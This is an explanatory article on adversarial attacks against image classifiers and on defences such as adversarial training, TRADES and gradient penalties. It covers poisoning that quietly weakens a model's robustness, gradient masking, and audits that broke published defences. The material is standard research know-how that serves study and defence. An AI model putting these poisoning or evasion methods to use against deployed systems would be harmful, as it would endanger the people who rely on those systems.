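# How attacks on a model's gradients and input features weaken its resistance to later attacks, and how far adversarial training protects it

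## What does it mean to weaken a model's resistance to attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its best-known topic is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a trained model makes a mistake. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign with small alterations, which an image classifier can label as a speed-limit sign although a driver would still read it correctly. Changing the input of a finished model in this way is called an evasion attack. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the data from which the model learns.

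An attacker can also interfere with training to make a later attack easier. The interference does not have to cause any visible error during training. It may be enough to leave a model that performs normally on ordinary inputs but is easier to fool later. Describing this damage exactly requires a few definitions, the most important of which concern gradients.

### One loss, two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its output depends on its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. The loss function L(θ, x, y) is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label y and large when it assigns a low one.

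Since the loss depends on both the weights and the input, it has a gradient with respect to each. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∂L/∂θ, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Training computes it on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The gradient with respect to the input, ∂L/∂x, treats the weights as fixed and gives the same information about each pixel. The same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both at little cost. Training uses the weight gradient to bring the loss down, and an evasion attacker uses the input gradient to push it up.

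Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so FGSM raises or lowers every pixel by exactly ε in a single step. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

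A single step relies on the slope at the starting point holding for the whole distance, which in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the region of allowed changes. If no pixel may change by more than ε, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the region.

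PGD can stop at a local maximum, so a stronger attack might find inputs with a higher loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. This remains unproven, and they acknowledge that gradient methods could miss isolated points with a much higher loss.

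### How small changes add up

A linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses class A if the score is positive or class B if it is negative. One example has a score of 0.5, so the model chooses A.

An attacker can now change each input by 0.1. She lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but a thousand of them lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, which reverses the decision. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03.

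If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same, and an image has many pixels. For a linear model, FGSM finds exactly the worst such change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

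The example also shows how one model can be more resistant than another. To bring the first model's score to zero, an attacker must change each input by 0.5 ÷ (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.05. A second model might reach the same score of 0.5 using only ten inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.1, and ignore the rest. Its weights add up to 1 in magnitude rather than 10, so the attacker must change each of those inputs by 0.5, ten times as much. The two models could be equally accurate on ordinary data, so someone who steered training from the second solution towards the first would make the model much easier to attack, possibly without changing its accuracy.

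Researchers dispute how far this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear function in each of a very large number of regions. If the linear explanation held, the original image and its FGSM version should lie in roughly the same region. But the path between them crossed many regions, and FGSM directions tended to cross more than random directions did. The accumulation argument is mathematically sound, but it cannot fully explain why deep networks fail.

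### Accuracy, robust accuracy and three budgets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. The two can differ greatly. One MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but its accuracy was only 6.4% under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3.

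Strictly, an input should count towards robust accuracy only if no allowed change produces an error. Nobody can check every change to an image, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower. Mądry and colleagues trained a network adversarially, on inputs altered at each step to raise its current loss, and then attacked it. The same network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The overestimate is sometimes far larger because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients can mislead attacks although allowed changes would still cause errors.

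Xiong and colleagues describe another way to measure resistance, which is to find the smallest change to each input that causes an error and report its size. The values 0.05 and 0.5 for the two linear models are measurements of this kind. Most poisoning experiments instead fix the size of the change and report robust accuracy.

"Size" needs a definition too. The most common is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 counts how many pixels have changed, by whatever amount. Whichever distance an experiment uses, up to three separate limits can appear in it:

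- The test budget, written ε, is the largest change that the evasion attacker may make to a test input. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, gives an L∞ distance of 8/255 as the standard for CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.
- The poison budget is the largest change that a poisoning attacker may make to each training input.
- The defence budget is the size of change against which the developer trains the model adversarially.

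The defence budget and the test budget need not be equal, and a robust accuracy means little unless both are given. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a defence budget of 0.3 kept most of its accuracy up to a test budget of 0.3, then lost it abruptly at slightly larger ones. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, budgets above 0.5 make no sense, because an attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square that no classifier could identify.

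Researchers also set these budgets for convenience, and real attackers don't have to keep to a small L∞ distance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

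An attacker weakens a model's resistance to evasion if the model's robust accuracy, at a fixed test budget, ends up lower than it would have been after the same training without the attacker. Clean accuracy may or may not fall as well.

### Robust and non-robust features

Why would training ever prefer the fragile solution? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the fragile patterns are often real and informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average:

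E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

They call it robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second, even at γ = 0. It helps the model classify ordinary data, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such a feature, because using it still lowers the loss.

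Ilyas and colleagues also study a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. In an invented example, the first input has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Used alone, the first input gives the right class about 84% of the time and the second about 98%, because the second varies so little. If the two inputs vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. This gives weights of 1 and 40, so the classifier relies more on the second input, which is better evidence of the class. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second input by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier is wrong even though the first input, which has a much larger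 difference between the classes, has not changed.

The main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether photographs contain features like that. They take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a different target class, say "cat". They alter the image, within a small limit, until a normally trained model classifies it as a cat, and store it with the label "cat". To a person, the image still looks like a dog with the wrong label. They do this to the whole training set, train a new model on the altered set in the ordinary way, and test that model on unaltered images with their correct labels.

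With target classes chosen at random, the new model reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the normal data. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10%. In a harder version, a fixed rule sets the target, so every dog is labelled "cat". A model that learned from visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and would be wrong on the real test set, but the new model still reached 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the figures were 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for the fixed rule.

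One objection to the result with random targets is that the alterations might carry over a little of the cat's visible features. A replication found that this leak accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. The leak is a much less likely explanation in the harder version, which uses a fixed rule, because there the visible features count against the right answer.

A companion experiment in the same paper is perhaps more relevant to poisoning. Ilyas and colleagues built a new set of training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. For each original, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the model's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images, with no adversarial training, produced a model with good clean accuracy and a fair degree of robust accuracy. When they used the features of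 a normally trained model instead, clean accuracy was again good but robust accuracy was almost zero. The same held for models with a different architecture. So the training data alone can determine how resistant a model becomes when the training method is held constant. The experiment falls short of a poisoning attack, however, because Ilyas and colleagues replaced every image and kept to no poison budget.

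The theory has limits. The researchers who proposed it do not claim that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of examples that do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to explaining vulnerability purely in terms of data, and re-examines the features under other ways of training. The narrower finding, that standard image sets contain fragile patterns from which a model can learn to classify, does not depend on resolving these disagreements.

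### Where an attacker can intervene, and what comes later

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether they target training or the deployed model, and by what the attacker controls. Their terms fit attacks that weaken a model's resistance reasonably well, with one gap.

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls training data inserts or modifies examples. If the attacker can change the examples but not their labels, the attack is called clean-label poisoning. This restriction is realistic wherever someone else does the labelling, such as when antivirus software labels files that strangers submit.

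Other attackers corrupt the gradients rather than the data. They mostly get the chance in federated learning, where many participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines them into one model. A participant can send a false update. NIST calls this model poisoning, a term that also covers tampering by a supplier of the model.

Attackers can also exploit fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Many organisations download a trained model and fine-tune it on their own data, and anyone who influences that data can undo properties the model originally had. The taxonomy includes the poisoning of fine-tuning data under poisoning attacks in general, without a separate heading for this stage.

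However an attacker weakens a model, the damage shows only under a later attack. One kind of later attack is evasion, as NIST uses the term, in which the attacker alters an input at test time. Evasion does not always require the model's weights. An attacker without them can estimate gradients from repeated queries, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and transfer it.

The other attack is a harmful batch later in training, which targets the weights θ instead of the input x. If the batch produces a gradient g, one training step moves the weights to θ − ηg, and the loss on clean data changes by roughly −η times the inner product of g and ∂L/∂θ. A batch whose gradient points against the clean-data gradient therefore raises the loss. Near the end of training, ∂L/∂θ is close to zero, so the damage depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. A model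 is resistant in this sense if it loses little accuracy to such a batch. Earlier interference could leave the weights where the loss rises steeply in all directions, and ordinary test accuracy would not reveal it. There is no general reason to expect a model that resists altered inputs to resist harmful batches, or the reverse.

For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning mainly into availability attacks, which make a model useless in general, and integrity attacks, which produce particular wrong outputs. Poisoning that only makes a later attack easier does neither at first, and their index has no separate class for it. They describe backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a chosen trigger in the input, as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Poisoning followed by evasion also involves control of both, although two different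 people could carry out the two steps. They say that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics such as accuracy and precision. Those metrics are measured on unaltered inputs, so they would not change if only robust accuracy fell.

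## How does adversarial training make a model resistant?

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce within the defence budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples, and S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than the defence budget. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights until that change does little harm. If the inner loss were close to zero for every input, no allowed change could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

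The two linear models described earlier show why this objective favours the more resistant model. Both gave the example a score of 0.5, so their ordinary loss is the same. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.5, for the model with a thousand small weights, but by only 0.1, to 0.4, for the model with ten larger ones. The loss on the altered inputs is therefore lower for the model with ten weights.

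### One training step

For a deep network nobody has a formula for the worst change, so developers approximate it with PGD. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, one training step ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point, with seven steps of size 2 and a defence budget of 8/255.
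3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Training then discards the altered images. By the time it uses the same photograph again, the weights have changed, so PGD has to compute a new alteration for them. A set of adversarial examples made once and added to the training set would soon be out of date.

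The weight update treats the worst alteration as fixed, even though it depends on the weights and changes with them. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and most networks of the time used ReLU units, which are not smooth: they pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, which leaves a kink at zero. The practical justification is that the loss on altered images fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

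The outcome also depends on the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. PGD can still defeat a model trained against a single large FGSM step. Network size matters because a boundary that separates the training images may still pass through the small box of allowed changes around some of them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to be more complicated. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made their network ten times wider.

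Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) still use the same min-max objective in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They build their own defence on it, with ten PGD steps and a defence budget of 8/255.

### The cost of the inner attack

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so a training step with K steps of PGD takes 2K + 2 passes, or K + 1 times as many as an ordinary step. With ten PGD steps, that is 22 passes instead of 2.

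Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, counted passes in the same way and calculated that three-step training should take four times as much compute as ordinary training. On their hardware it took 3.9 times as long, at 2.94 seconds per batch against 0.75. Counting arithmetic operations gives a somewhat lower figure than counting passes, because an attack step needs only the input gradient and can skip computing the weight gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a ten-step iteration at nine times the compute of an ordinary one.

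### TRADES and the price of stability

The min-max objective gives the developer no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for resistance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error rate under attack into exactly two parts. The first is the share of inputs the model gets wrong even when they are unaltered. The second is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%. Its 43.4% error under attack therefore consisted of 15.1% that it got wrong anyway and 28.3% that the attack turned from right to wrong.

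Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output, a list of class probabilities, and x′ is any allowed alteration of x. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The right-hand term measures how far an attacker can push the output away from f(x). It does not contain the label y, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images. At x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD would never leave its starting point. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before running the attack.

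The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it while training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it again to 5 lowered clean accuracy to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy to 50.6%. The first increase thus added about 18 points of robust accuracy for a loss of 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while the second added only about 6 for a loss of 5.3. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

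With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached the 56.6% given above, while the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% under the same attack. Much of this gain turned out to depend on when training stopped rather than on a better loss function.

### Penalizing the input gradient instead

It's possible to aim for the same result without running an attack. For small changes the loss is roughly linear in the input, so the worst allowed change is the FGSM step. This raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, a sum known as its L1 norm. So a developer can add that quantity to the loss directly:

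L(θ, x, y) + c · ε · ‖∂L/∂x‖₁

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Updating the weights then requires the derivative of a gradient, which takes a second round of backpropagation.

Adversarial training also produces small input gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared published ImageNet models with the same Swin Transformer architecture. The gradient's average L1 norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

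For years, though, penalizing the gradient worked much less well than training on attacks. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested a penalty on the gradient of the ordinary loss, using a five-layer network and CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was only 0.7% against a ten-step attack with a budget of 6/255. Accuracy rose to 25.8% when they instead penalized the gradient of the gap between the right class's score and the highest wrong class's score, measured before the scores become probabilities. This was a real improvement, but it fell far short of the near-immunity they claimed.

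Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got much better results with the plain penalty on the ordinary loss. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a budget of 4/255. The penalized model's robust accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% after three-step adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher (77.8% against 77.2%). They trained it only on unaltered images, using five passes per batch instead of the eight used in adversarial training.

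They attribute the earlier failures to ReLU. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which gives gradient descent little information about how to reduce the gradient itself. Smooth alternatives such as GELU have no such jumps. To test this, they took a ResNet-50 and changed only the activation function. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached a robust accuracy of 6.8% and its clean accuracy fell to 16.9%, while the GELU version reached 30.0% robust and 60.3% clean accuracy. Under adversarial training, switching to GELU raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6% to 32.6%. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines the same property under adversarial training and reports that resistance is best when the activation function's maximum second derivative, its sharpest curvature, lies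 between 4 and 10.

The penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training image, so the loss can still curve upwards further away. Consistent with this, adversarial training's lead over the penalty grew from 0.4 points at a test budget of 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gaps at the two smaller budgets may make the penalty look more effective than it is, because the adversarially trained model had been trained for a budget of 4/255.

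*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a training method that doesn't use input gradients. The method estimates the few input directions to which the network is most sensitive and penalizes the network's response to them. For inputs with 784 dimensions, removing seven such directions from an attacker's change eliminated about two thirds of the harm, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. Training takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training is still substantially better for large budgets.

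### Why resistance costs clean accuracy

With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points more than with adversarial training. One likely reason is that adversarial training stops the model from using non-robust features, which help predict the correct label. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

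In some cases, accuracy and robustness conflict. Zhang and colleagues imagine a line divided into bands of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that follows the bands is always right without an attack, but an attacker who can move points by up to ε can push any of them across a boundary, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Photographs resemble this example only where an allowed change alters what the picture shows. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this happened to roughly a tenth of the images that AutoAttack had altered.

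Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using an invented classification task. One input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Together they predict it almost perfectly, but a small shift in all of them makes them resemble those of the other class.

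In 5% of cases on this task, the sturdy input points to the wrong class and the faint inputs point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the faint inputs in at least four fifths of these conflicts. If an attacker reverses the faint inputs, the same kind of conflict arises in the 95% of cases where the sturdy input is right. The classifier again follows the faint inputs at least four fifths of the time, but now they are wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the sturdy input is right with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy cannot exceed e · p/(1 − p).

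The bound applies to every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a bigger network would help. Tsipras and colleagues also trained models on different-sized subsets of real image datasets. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, as other ways of varying the training data often do. As the number of examples grew, the adversarially trained models fell behind the ordinary ones in clean accuracy. A shortage of data alone does not easily explain this.

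Others attribute more of the accuracy loss to the models. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers have to be more complex than accurate ones, and that accuracy falls when the available models are too simple. The small networks that collapsed to a single answer are an extreme case. The same paper describes an earlier theorem that, as the budget shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to the classifier with the shortest decision boundary among those with the best possible clean accuracy. The accuracy loss therefore disappears in the limit, but the theorem doesn't show how large it must be at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

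Robust learning can also need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes. One response is robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled images and a new model then trains adversarially on these and the original data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this method with TRADES. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits this kind of method with improving the trade-off between accuracy and resistance.

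Tsipras and colleagues proved that making a classifier robust can inherently reduce its accuracy, but they built their task so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. Nobody has shown that photographs are like that, and people can mostly still recognize an altered picture, which is some evidence that they aren't. Extra data recovers part of the lost accuracy, so at least that part of the loss comes from the limits of current training sets. How much would remain with unlimited data and larger models is unknown.

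### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training data. Adversarial training behaves differently. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the altered training images went on falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

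| Dataset | Budget (L∞) | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure varied by several points from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. Changing the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the decline and lowered the peak. The network was not too large, since wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, though they also declined after their peak. The size of the budget does affect overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows severe overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and much less at 2/255.

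There is no agreed explanation, but several accounts involve the labels. An altered image keeps its original label with full certainty, even if the alteration has made the image ambiguous, and a network that keeps training will eventually memorize such cases. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work in which softer labels, which assign some probability to the other classes, reduced the problem.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked the model on them during training and kept the version that did best. For a ResNet-18, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they would have got by using the test set to choose.

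Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with the original PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%, so its published result had relied on an early version of the model. When they stopped the original PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the attack used to evaluate TRADES, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new algorithms. TRADES still lets the developer adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but this comparison gives no reason to think that its loss function makes a model more resistant than PGD training does.

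Penalizing large weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images are standard treatments for overfitting, but each left the final model with lower robust accuracy than early stopping alone. Only extra data improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and still stopping early, raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Later recipes rely heavily on this. Bartoldson and colleagues train on images from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10, so they can make as many new examples as they need. In most of their scaling experiments, they used each image only once, which gave the network little opportunity to memorize any of them. They combine this with TRADES, slightly softened labels and weight averaging. In weight averaging, the developer keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the finished model. Here, the new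 average after each update is 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights. Averaging evens out the swings between updates, which can be large for robust accuracy late in training.

The best way to use additional computation depends on the quality of the generated images. With the poorest images in the study, the best use of ten times as much computation was to train a network about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many images. With much better images, the factors were about 3.6 and 2.7, because the network learned more from each new image. The strongest model in the study trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 for every real photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set.

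## When is a model's resistance only apparent?

Gradient masking can make a fragile model look resistant, because most measurements of robust accuracy rely on attacks that follow the input gradient. It can also distort a comparison between a tampered model and an untampered one. If only one of them masks its gradients, the difference in measured robust accuracy partly reflects the attack's weakness against that model.

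Rounding the input can cause masking. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced brightness levels before passing the image to a classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But the levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 in a chosen direction still moves nearly half the pixels to a neighbouring level, and the classifier behind the rounding is as fragile as before.

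Ordinary training can have a similar effect. The gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds its probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, the gradient at a correctly classified image is zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers on voting data, found zero gradients in two trained networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

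### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Some defences necessarily mask gradients because of how they are built. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and an attack for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the attacker can use a derivative of 1, as if the pixel had not changed at all. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong and the attack may need more steps, but it still finds errors.

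Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on each run. The gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient from the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the input through a long series of steps, for instance to move an image gradually towards typical training images. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps had a derivative of 0.8, the gradient would shrink to about two ten-billionths of its original size. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the steps by searching only among images that they would leave unchanged, or can approximate their derivative, as with rounding.

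Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading venue for machine learning. They chose nine that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Four of the seven show how large the overestimates were:

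| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as rebuilding the image from patches of clean images) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards likelier ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

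The developers of thermometer encoding had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached alone. Training had used a weak attack, so the model had learned to resist only that attack. The original results already suggested a problem, because adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so full access should lower accuracy at least as much.

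The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood the audit. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated gradients. The only other defense to withstand the audit was a variant of adversarial training with much lower claimed robustness.

Later audits found the same problem in newer defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen recent defences from major conferences, even though the developers had tried to design attacks specifically against their own defences. Talluri reviews several other audits. One ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Another found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under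 some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight, so adversarially trained models need checking too. Diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, lost its apparent resistance once researchers computed its gradients correctly and sampled enough of its randomness. A second team confirmed that result independently.

### Catastrophic overfitting

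Masking also arises by accident when developers use FGSM instead of PGD to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. This often works well for a while, but then the model's resistance collapses. In a run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, but the model still resisted FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It removes almost all of the model's robust accuracy at once, unlike robust overfitting, which lowers it gradually. The training loss doesn't show in advance that the collapse will happen.

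FGSM tests only one point for each image, at the full distance allowed. Training can therefore lower the loss at that point without lowering it on the way there. Take an invented example with two classes and a defence budget of 8/255. Let t be the distance from the original image along the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, and let the loss be

L(t) = 0.2 + 0.3t − 0.0375t²

The loss is 0.2 at the original image and again at t = 8, where FGSM lands, so the model appears completely resistant. But at t = 4 the loss is 0.8, the correct class has a probability of only 45%, and the model gets the image wrong. PGD with steps of 2 climbs to t = 4 and stops because the slope there is zero.

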